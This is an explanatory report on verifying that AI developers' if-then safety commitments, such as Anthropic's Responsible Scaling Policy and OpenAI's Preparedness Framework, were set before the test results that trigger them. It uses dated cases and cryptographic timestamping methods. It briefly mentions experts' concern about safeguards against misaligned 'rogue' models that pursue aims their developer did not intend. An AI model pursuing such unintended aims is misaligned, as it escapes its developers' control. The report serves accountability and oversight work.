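# How to verify that an AI developer's if-then safety commitments came before the test results that trigger them

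## What "set before the results" means and why it matters

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that stated safeguards, restrictions or a pause will follow if one of its models shows a stated capability. Developers publish these promises in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, formulated the idea in early 2023, according to its policy director, Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. By early 2025, up to twenty companies had signed a pledge, first made at a summit in Seoul, to write similar policies.

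According to Painter, if-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the pace of AI can sign the same text. The text gives a plan to those who expect dangerous systems soon, and those who think the danger is remote or imaginary give up little beyond the cost of testing if they are right. This works only if everyone signs before the evidence comes in, because a developer that already knows its test results takes no risk by signing.

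For the first year or so, the question was mostly academic because no model seemed close to the thresholds developers had set. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed. Once a commitment starts to constrain a developer, readers have reason to ask whether the developer wrote the terms before or after seeing the results.

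### The parts of a commitment and their separate dates

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, gives a fully worked example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He worries about a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it. A widely available model with the same knowledge would give expert advice to anyone who asked.

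The "if" in his example is a model that can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he says a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent, and the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field.

The "then" covers both use and storage. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can.

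Nobody can test the "if" directly, because the ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Karnofsky describes substitutes ranging from laboratory exercises with harmless stand-ins to quick question sets on chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind when he wrote. Because these quick tests are easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them is probably far from dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. The developer must therefore pick a score at which to act, and Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer so that safeguards start when the capability looks near.

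A safety framework expresses an if-then commitment as a capability threshold (the dangerous ability, usually described in words), tests with cut scores (the results that the developer treats as a sign that a model has reached or is near the threshold), and safeguards. A developer does not have to set all three on the same day.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) defines its thresholds in words but does not publish the test scores that would indicate a model has reached them. A model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI refers to "indicative thresholds" that it has "pre-determined", but gives neither numbers nor dates for them, so a reader cannot tell from the document alone whether OpenAI chose them a year before a test or a week before. An internal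 group of leaders weighs the scores as part of a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations. The framework assigns classes of safeguards to the High level but leaves the specific measures to be decided at each launch. For the more severe "Critical" level, it contains little more than an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

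Other developers have left similar gaps. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined its lower safeguard levels in detail but intentionally left the higher ones "largely undefined" because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. In a version of its policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company also deferred specifying some thresholds to a later version. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood when Karnofsky wrote his Carnegie Endowment primer, listed safeguards but did not assign particular ones to capability levels. Leaving such gaps is reasonable when the science is young, but it means the missing parts will be dated later, perhaps when a model already needs them.

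This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes security requirements that staff had defined over the preceding weeks, prompted at least in part by a separate security incident, and a monitoring rule that they added for Astra after the 7 August finding. By then the threshold was just over sixteen months old, but the monitoring rule was less than two weeks old. The additions made the rules stricter, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI was trying to evade its commitment. But a framework's publication date doesn't apply to rules added later, so a commitment is only as old as the newest part that determines what the developer must do.

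### What a known score changes

Suppose a model scores 64 percent on a biology test before its developer has settled the terms of its safety commitment. The developer could avoid expensive safeguards by setting the cutoff at 70 percent instead of 60. It could also replace the test with a harder one, weaken the safeguards until they cost nothing, or reword the threshold so that it covers help with building a whole weapon but not help with the difficult steps. A reader who has only the resulting document could not tell it from one written in good faith a year earlier.

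This can happen without dishonesty. Anthropic found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. (Anthropic says that in such cases it took the cautious reading and put the safeguards in place.) When the evidence is this ambiguous, people can reasonably argue for several different cut scores. Those who know which score would spare the company a delay will tend to find the argument for that score the most convincing.

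Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, and he was defending a decision to drop these requirements, which gave him a motive to dwell on their bad effects. Still, it is hard to see why an employee would invent such pressure, and anyone would expect it when a single judgment can halt a company's main business.

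### Existence, uniqueness and ignorance

When a developer claims to have set its terms before the results, it claims several things that need separate evidence.

Existence means that this exact text existed by a certain date. The text must match exactly because changing 60 to 70 in one line can reverse the outcome. A date typed on the cover proves very little, because the author can type any date.

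Uniqueness means that the text was the only commitment in force. A developer could write three policies with cut scores of 50, 70 and 90, date them all honestly, and then produce whichever one suits the result. All three would pass a test of existence. A company has a milder version of this problem if it keeps an internal document with different cut scores from the public one.

Ignorance means that the authors did not yet know the result. "Authors" must include everyone who could shape or approve the text. If the person who drafts two versions has seen no scores, but the executive who chooses between them has, the ignorance condition is not met.

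A single good record can establish existence. Uniqueness and ignorance are harder to establish because they are negative claims, namely that there was no rival text and no earlier knowledge. To believe them, an outsider needs reason to think that a rival text or an early test would have left a trace.

### The timing condition

Let C be the date the developer fixed the last decisive part of the commitment's text, K the date its writers first had informative evidence of the result, and R the date of the official result. Informative evidence is anything that should change a person's estimate of whether the model will reach the cut score, such as a trial run, a score from a partly trained version of the model, or a remark from a colleague who has seen either.

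K cannot be later than R, and it will often be earlier. OpenAI's framework provides for work on safeguards to start when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal determination, which assumes that staff have evidence by then. Outsiders can see this gap in the case of Astra. In August OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the formal designation on 1 September, after further evaluations and 25 days after the finding of 7 August. K must be somewhat earlier than 7 August, since somebody had to see the preliminary scores before OpenAI could draw that conclusion.

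An invented case shows why the gap matters. On 12 February, an engineer at an AI developer tries out a biology test on an unfinished model, which scores 58 percent, and mentions the score to the people drafting the company's safety framework. On 3 March, the company finalizes and publishes the framework with a cut score of 70 percent. On 10 March, it runs the official test, and no safeguards follow because the finished model scores 66 percent, below the cut score.

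Here C is 3 March, K is 12 February and R is 10 March, so the policy came before R but after K. The company can truthfully announce that it published its policy a week before the official test. But when the people who wrote the policy set the cut score, they had known roughly how well the model performed for nearly three weeks.

The claim worth proving is therefore C < K. Because K is never later than R, proving C < K also proves C < R. The reverse does not hold, as the invented company shows.

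Outsiders will seldom know C or K exactly, but they can manage with bounds. Let E be the existed-by date of the text, the date by which evidence shows that it already existed. Then C ≤ E. Let N be a not-before date for K, a date before which the authors cannot have had informative evidence. Then N ≤ K. If E falls before N, the order follows:

C ≤ E < N ≤ K

Suppose the invented company began training its model on 1 February. Nobody could have tested the model before then, so N is 1 February. A copy of the framework that an outsider had held since 20 January would meet the condition, but the version published on 3 March does not. Failing the condition doesn't prove which came first, but the record of the February trial shows that the authors already knew the results.

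To prove that a commitment came before the results, the evidence must show that nobody knew the score before a certain date. An email that mentions the score on 20 February shows only that someone knew it by then. It can expose a false claim but can't prove a true one, because the same person might have known a week earlier. A log of the official test run establishes R but not K.

Even if the condition is met, the company would have known something on 20 January from its previous model's scores. A definition of K strict enough to exclude all such hints would be nearly impossible to meet. In practice, K has to mean evidence from the model in question or an unfinished version of it, which is the only evidence anyone can prove the company lacked. Meeting the condition also does not show that the company had only one policy, since the developer with three undisclosed policies could satisfy the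 inequality with each of them.

### What order leaves open

A developer can set a threshold well before the results and still choose a bad threshold, or tests that are poor proxies for it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that the companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and that their tests were far easier than the tasks the thresholds described. He proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, so that readers could see what level of ability the threshold was meant to describe. Painter wanted outside researchers to check whether the tests are good proxies for the thresholds.

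They also do not make a text precise. OpenAI published its framework about ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, yet OpenAI and safety experts still disagreed about what the framework required. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), the experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to put in place the required safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that these safeguards are required only when a High cyber rating comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Both readings are possible, because in the April 2025 text those words appear in the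 column that describes the risk but not in the column that lists the required safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists the same requirement with the word "probably".

Whether the developer will keep its commitment is a separate question. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with public goals, as its policy had always allowed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky thinks such policies never needed to be ironclad, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it set in public. If he is right, the dates still matter, because a company that can quietly rewrite the standard after seeing the results can avoid that embarrassment without meeting the original standard.

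## Published policies and their version histories

Rewriting a safety standard embarrasses a company only if somebody notices, and outsiders notice mostly by reading the dated policy versions, change logs and new-model reports that developers publish. Journalists, researchers and web archives keep copies of these documents, so a reader can check whether a developer altered one after publishing it.

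An outsider's copy of a published policy is good evidence that the developer had written the policy by the time the outsider obtained it. It is weaker evidence that the developer had written no other commitments, since a company can keep documents private. The policy's date is no evidence of which test scores its writers had already seen.

### What each kind of record can date

Anthropic keeps an unusually full record of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A single page lists and links to eight versions, from version 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, to version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, so readers can look up which version was in force on a given day. But the dates are the company's own, and a policy can take effect internally before it is published. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic published a revised policy on how staff report violations, which it had released internally in February.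 Outsiders could confirm the publication date, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the date of the internal release.

Readers who rely on a change log are likely to miss whatever its author leaves out. In the log on that page, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 in February 2026 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and described the new reports it would publish, but did not mention there that the rewrite had dropped cyber operations from the capabilities the policy covers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares three companies' frameworks, points out the deletion. The deletion removed little from the written policy, because version 2.2 had said that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic still tests for these abilities.

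Anthropic released Mythos Preview six weeks after the rewrite. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten runs, which Claude Opus 4.6 had never done. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic no longer had a cyber category. The public record does not show whether Anthropic had tested an early version of the model before finishing the rewrite.

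A marked-up comparison, or redline, prevents this kind of omission by showing every changed word. Anthropic offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include its two largest revisions. In May 2025 the page had a redline only for the latest change. Readers can make the missing comparisons themselves from the full texts, provided Anthropic has not changed the old files.

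Copies held by third parties remove the need to trust the company about when a policy was published or changed. The best known collection is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. A copy from 3 March shows that the text was public by that date, but it may have been published earlier. If the next copy is from 20 April and differs, the text could have changed at any time in those seven weeks. Developers also tend to put their frameworks in separate documents, and an archive may have saved the page that links to a document but not the document itself.

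News reports and databases can also confirm dates. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) appeared the next day, so OpenAI cannot have backdated that version by more than about a day. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, dates the first version, OpenAI (2023), to 18 December 2023.

News timestamps can be off by hours, which matters only when the gap between commitment and test result is very short. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, TIME published an article about the model, withdrew it, and restored it at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, stamped 6:45. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggests that someone mixed up the time zones. Reporters can also be wrong about a policy's text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules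 after the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that most of the Preparedness Framework dated from December 2023, although OpenAI had revised its capability categories and risk levels in April 2025.

Automated trackers reread a page at intervals and report any differences. ConductAtlas (2026) compared copies of OpenAI's page on its Frontier Governance Framework from 21 July and 11 August 2026 and logged an "update", but only the page's list of featured articles had changed. The comparison still has some value, because OpenAI announced its finding about Astra between those dates and the rest of the page stayed the same. But the page has only eight sentences, so it is presumably an announcement and not the framework itself. If OpenAI had replaced the linked document, this comparison would not have detected it.

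With most new models, developers also publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the safeguards they chose. The result can be no newer than the card, and the public often first learns from the card what the test was. If a developer publishes a limit and a score within that limit on the same day, readers cannot tell which came first. Anthropic's current approach makes such same-day publication more likely. Anterola and colleagues observe that version 3.2 of its policy, unlike earlier versions, does not name in advance the evaluations that would show that a model had crossed a biological or chemical threshold. Anthropic instead decides in the system card which evaluations would show this.

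### The autonomy score that Anthropic seemed to move

Anthropic's first policy, version 1.0 from September 2023, set a numerical threshold for stronger safeguards. The company sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-2 as the baseline. A model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs of an ability to replicate and survive without human help. Each task was meant to take a human expert between two and eight hours. An appendix listed five tasks, but Anthropic called them placeholders and said they would almost certainly change.

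In its 2024 report on tests of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called a score of 50 percent on a suite of five tasks a "yellow line", a warning level below the real threshold. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. After Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, a critic accused the company of demoting its threshold to a warning.

An Anthropic employee replied that staff used "yellow line" for the score above which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, so only the vocabulary had changed. Another reader then compared the policy with the report and found that version 1.0 referred to "the tasks listed" in an appendix, but the appendix defined a type of task and gave the five as examples. On that reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic apologized and corrected the claim elsewhere.

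The apology did not settle whether the tasks were a fair test. The reader who had defended Anthropic thought the company had either used a poor warning test or come to regard the tasks as too easy without saying so. Anthropic had also disclosed a related problem in its log entry of 15 October 2024. It wrote that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest evaluations without updating the policy, and that the old text could be read as requiring an update. It considered the new tasks a stronger test of the same two-to-eight-hour standard.

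The critic had good reason to look for a change but was wrong about where it was. The 50 percent figure dates from September 2023, and the Claude 3 Opus results date from 2024. But there is no public record of when the model's tasks were chosen, and harder tasks would have lowered its score.

Version 2.0 then replaced the 50 percent figure with a threshold based on whether a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI development. This threshold is arguably closer to the danger that matters, but outsiders no longer have a published score to compare test results with.

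### The promise to define ASL-4

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and specifically to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. On 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete reported the same day that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4.

A company spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, after which the levels referred to sets of safeguards. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations" and that the current policy had none. In the public argument that followed, an Anthropic employee said that the company had tested Opus 4 against two higher thresholds and found that it reached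 neither. Critics replied that one of those thresholds required only ASL-3 safeguards.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had described the next dangerous abilities in words and had some way to test for them. But it had promised to define the tests before training the model, and the employee referred critics to the system card for those tests. A system card published with the model cannot show that the tests were defined before training, even if they were.

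Anthropic did record, in the change log at the end of the policy document, that it had decided "not to maintain" its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Obsolete corrected its article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline linked from its version page. The version page itself lists, under 31 March 2025, a new commitment to re-evaluate capability thresholds whenever Anthropic moves to stronger safeguards. According to a comment on the article, this replaced the old commitment. A reader who relied on the version page alone would not have learned that the old commitment had been dropped.

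The deletion therefore probably dates from 31 March, about seven weeks before the release, though the spokesperson's answer pointed to October 2024. If March is right, Anthropic dropped the promise shortly before it was due. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and that the company expected future models to be near or over the threshold soon. This evidence came from an earlier model, so it does not count towards K. It is not publicly known whether anyone had tested an unfinished Opus 4 by the end of March.

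### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the same release, Anthropic put version 2.2 of its policy into effect. It described the change as a minor revision to a footnote about who might steal a model's weights. The ASL-3 security standard had excused the company from defending against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision widened that exemption to sophisticated insiders in general.

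The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have no lasting access and cannot request temporary access. How much the footnote weakens the standard depends on how many employees can request access, and critics could not find that number. If most technical staff can, the standard no longer covers many of the people best placed to steal a model.

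Anthropic argued that theft adds little to the danger of amateurs using a model to make weapons, which ASL-3 was meant to address. Critics answered that others might steal a valuable model for their own reasons and that it could then spread to anyone. They also objected to the timing, because when a company lowers a requirement days before having to meet it, people may suspect it was going to fail.

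To judge the timing, readers need to know when Anthropic first concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but Anthropic has not published that date. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic says that it decided to apply stronger protections to its next model after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its announcement, it says that it made the decision "in the lead up to" the release of Opus 4. The two accounts are compatible, but they allow for any date within a period of about three months.

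The decision can hardly have come after 14 May, though. By the release, Anthropic had put more than 100 new security controls in place, and outside auditors had reviewed an earlier design of them. It had also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, on its new filters while they were in use on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic could not have done all this in the eight days between 14 May and the release. The people who approved the footnote almost certainly knew that ASL-3 was about to apply to a real model, and they were in a position to know how their safeguards compared with the old wording.

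The published documents don't show whether Anthropic broke its policy. The company may have had temporary measures that met the stricter standard but were too costly to keep. Or a late security review may have found a weakness, which the company then compensated for until it changed the policy's text. But if Anthropic made its finding before 14 May and its safeguards met only the weaker standard, it was out of compliance until the new footnote took effect.

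Anthropic's general defense is that it applied ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that Opus 4 needed it. This defense is limited because, by Anthropic's own summary, its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. In its report, Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which comes close to saying that the condition had been met.

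The version history did at least help a critic, who used the redline Anthropic had posted to publish a detailed objection the day after the release. Without the redline, readers could easily have missed a changed footnote in a long policy.

### OpenAI's revision and o3

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April 2025, one day before OpenAI released o3, then its most advanced reasoning model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi also says the update came "right before" the release. A Fortune article from 16 April independently confirms that the new version was public by then.

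OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company reduced its risk levels to two, High and Critical, and removed persuasion from the framework, which it would instead handle through its rules on model behavior and product use. The revised framework set full thresholds for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication and several other dangers became "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests.

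A company must test a model before releasing it, so some staff had seen o3's scores by 15 April. This holds even if the testing was hurried. Obsolete cites an April Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. K therefore falls before anyone outside the company could confirm the new text, so the revision fails the timing condition for o3.

That does not prove that the scores influenced the text. OpenAI could have finished the document in January and published it in April, or kept the results from the people who drafted it, though it did not describe any such separation. It wrote that it had "learned a great deal from our own testing", which is a sensible way to improve a framework but means that the framework was not written without knowledge of test results. To show that the revision was independent of o3's scores, OpenAI would need dated drafts and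 a record of who had seen which scores.

### A threshold reworded after models met it

In the 2025 cases, outsiders had to infer what the developer knew when it changed its text, but in spring 2026 Anthropic stated what it knew openly. One of its thresholds, for novel chemical and biological weapons, covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote in its April system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that if one took the wording "at face value", this model and many others already gave significant help to people working towards such weapons.

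Anthropic nevertheless found that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold. It said that the face-value reading was "very literal" and did not match the risks the policy addressed, and that it would probably revise the wording. On 26 May it published version 3.3, which revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

The test results came before the new policy text. The old version applied to Opus 4.7, which met its threshold on a literal reading, and the developer decided that the wording was wrong. It may well have been, since a threshold that many ordinary models already meet is a poor indicator of catastrophic risk, and the company was open about the problem before it changed anything. But a developer that wanted to escape an inconvenient threshold would give the same explanation, so a reader can't determine from the dates whether the change was a correction or an evasion.

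Anthropic did not mention in its change log entry for version 3.3 that a model had met the old wording. That fact is in the system card, so a reader needs both documents to learn why the timing mattered. The new wording can still bind later models if Anthropic had no evidence about them by 26 May.

### Two verdicts under OpenAI's 2025 text

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and classified it as High in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues call this "a functioning threshold commitment", with a condition specified in advance, a test result that clearly crossed it, and documented consequences. OpenAI did add safeguards and start a program to control access to the model's cyber abilities. The condition was also public about a year before the release.

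But OpenAI's April 2025 text defines High by capability and names no test or score. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this threshold "pretty vague". Anterola and colleagues cite GPT-5.5's result on a 32-step simulated attack, which it completed in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview later completed the same attack in six of ten.

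This result cannot have been the trigger, because OpenAI had already treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in February, and that model failed to complete the attack in any of its ten runs. Anterola and colleagues propose a first successful completion as a minimum threshold for all companies. That would be easier to check than OpenAI's wording, but it was not OpenAI's rule in April 2026. The case shows that OpenAI acted on a description it had already published, but not that it had set a cutoff score in advance.

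Later that year, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, and this is the better-documented case. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, says that the company reached this finding "last night", based on expert assessments and tests "over the past few days". That dates the finding to 6 August, although OpenAI later gave the date as 7 August. The first informative scores arrived at the start of the month or earlier.

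From May 2026 OpenAI had two public frameworks, which raises the question of which one applied. OpenAI (2026) presented the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August and September the company judged Astra under the Preparedness Framework. Its 1 September announcement linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its post about the April 2025 version.

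An outsider's copy can also be used to check the wording. Anterola and colleagues reproduced the Critical threshold in a paper dated 20 July 2026, before OpenAI announced anything about Astra. In their copy, a model is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's August announcement gives the same two conditions but omits the word "tool-augmented". On 1 September OpenAI described Astra's abilities as those it has "with the right tools and access", so the omission seems to have made no difference.

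The threshold therefore meets the timing condition about as well as any published text could. It was public in April 2025. OpenAI has not said when it began training Astra, so there is no firm earliest date for Astra's test scores. But OpenAI was only just releasing o3 that April, and it is very unlikely that it already had scores from an unfinished Astra.

The tests were newer than the threshold. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, the company designed an internal version after it saw the score, using 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Experts also watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take control of an operating system. As with the monitoring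 rule that OpenAI added for Astra, the internal test's late date is no cause for suspicion, because the test supported a finding that delayed the company's own product.

The promised rewrite is harder to place in time because OpenAI published neither a draft nor a date. On 18 August the company wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together and reflect the abilities of future models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was already rewriting the document. Two weeks later OpenAI found that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release "under our Preparedness Framework". Its *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical rating under the same framework name on 3 September, the day Astra came out.

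No new version seems to have appeared since. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, offers initial guidelines for the structured safety arguments that the company now wants before large training runs. It says OpenAI is still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development. These posts are dated evidence of what OpenAI says it does, but they do not replace the 2025 thresholds.

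OpenAI's rewrite will come too late to count as a prior commitment for Astra or for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI has already built and is holding back until it meets the company's safety standards. For later models, much depends on whether OpenAI publishes the new text before it starts testing them.

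## Cryptographic timestamps and sealed commitments

A developer that doesn't want to publish its thresholds before testing a model can prove later that it wrote them beforehand. It computes a short code from the text, publishes the code and keeps the text private. Once it reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one. A match is very good evidence that the text existed when the code was published. It doesn't show that this was the only text the developer committed to, because a developer can publish as many codes as it likes.

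The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash, written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer behind the free timestamping service OpenTimestamps, shows this by changing one byte in a block of Bitcoin transactions. The hash that summarizes the block began with 007ee445 before the change and 87808e5a after. If an AI developer changed a cut score from 60 to 70 in a long policy, the policy's hash would change just as completely.

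This works as evidence only if nobody can find two different texts with the same hash, called a collision. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible texts than hashes. But finding one for SHA-256 by the best general method would take about 2^128 attempts (a 39-digit number), far more than any computer could make.

### Hiding the text until later

A plain hash commits the developer to a short text but doesn't hide it. Suppose the secret is a cut score, a whole number from 0 to 100, and the developer publishes its hash. Anyone with a laptop can hash all 101 possible numbers in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Putting the number into a sentence doesn't help if people can guess the wording, because there are still only 101 versions of the sentence.

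The developer therefore adds a long random number. It writes the text m, draws a random number r of, say, 256 bits, joins the two end to end, and publishes

c = H(r || m)

where H is the hash function and || means "followed by". Later it reveals r and m, and readers compute the hash for themselves. Until then, someone who wants to test the guess "70" would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values.

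Cryptographers call c a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic audits of AI models, requires a commitment scheme to be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot feasibly open the same c to two different texts. The random number makes the scheme hiding, and the difficulty of finding collisions makes it binding.

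The developer must also fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise, if the joined string ends in 85, the developer could claim either that the cut score was 85 or that the 8 was the last digit of r and the cut score was 5. Both readings give the same hash, so the developer could choose either cut score without breaking any cryptography.

A binding commitment also doesn't show what the developer knew when making it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. The company can't switch models afterwards, but it could have picked the model to suit the audit.

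### Who vouches for the date

The text of a commitment doesn't show when it was written, so the developer has to get a date from somewhere else. Git, the program that most software teams use to track changes, takes its dates from the author's computer, and the author can set them to anything. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) relies on Git times to show that its plan came before its data. By that record, the researchers filed the plan at 22:41 on 12 August and had their first data at 23:58. These times may well be right, but readers have only the researchers' word for them.

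A hash doesn't prove that a plan is unchanged if only the author keeps the hash. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) puts each plan's hash in the plan's header, and software recomputes it at every change, which catches accidental edits. But someone who deliberately rewrote the plan could also replace the hash, and this would not show unless an outsider had already copied the original hash.

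*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) explains how to get a trustworthy date from a service that might be dishonest. The paper first considers a service that keeps a copy of every document. Such a service can read its clients' secrets and lose their files. It is safer for clients to send only a hash of the document, which the service signs together with the time, but the service can still sign a false date for a client who pays it to.

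Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the certificates. Each contains a serial number, the time, the client's identification number, the hash of the client's document, and data from the previous certificate, including the previous client's hash. To back-date a document, the service would have to get the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. A skeptic can check by asking the next client for its certificate, then the client after that, and so on. Haber and Stornetta concede that the service could still invent a chain of clients long enough to exhaust the skeptic.

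Printing the chain's current hash in a newspaper makes this fraud much harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and publishes its current hash in the New York Times. A forger would have to alter copies of the paper in libraries around the world. Haber and Stornetta's later abstract for *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* says that the method depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available. A certificate places a document between the requests before and after it, which may be seconds or days apart, depending on traffic. Readers who trust only the newspaper can date a document only to the interval between printed hashes.

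Most commercial services don't use a chain, so users have to trust the service itself. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out the internet standard RFC 3161, under which a timestamp authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when it arrived. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, the finest precision of any method here. But the timestamp is reliable only if the authority is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key. RFC 3161 also allows an organization to run an authority for its own internal use. A timestamp from an AI developer's in-house authority would add little to the developer's own word about the date.

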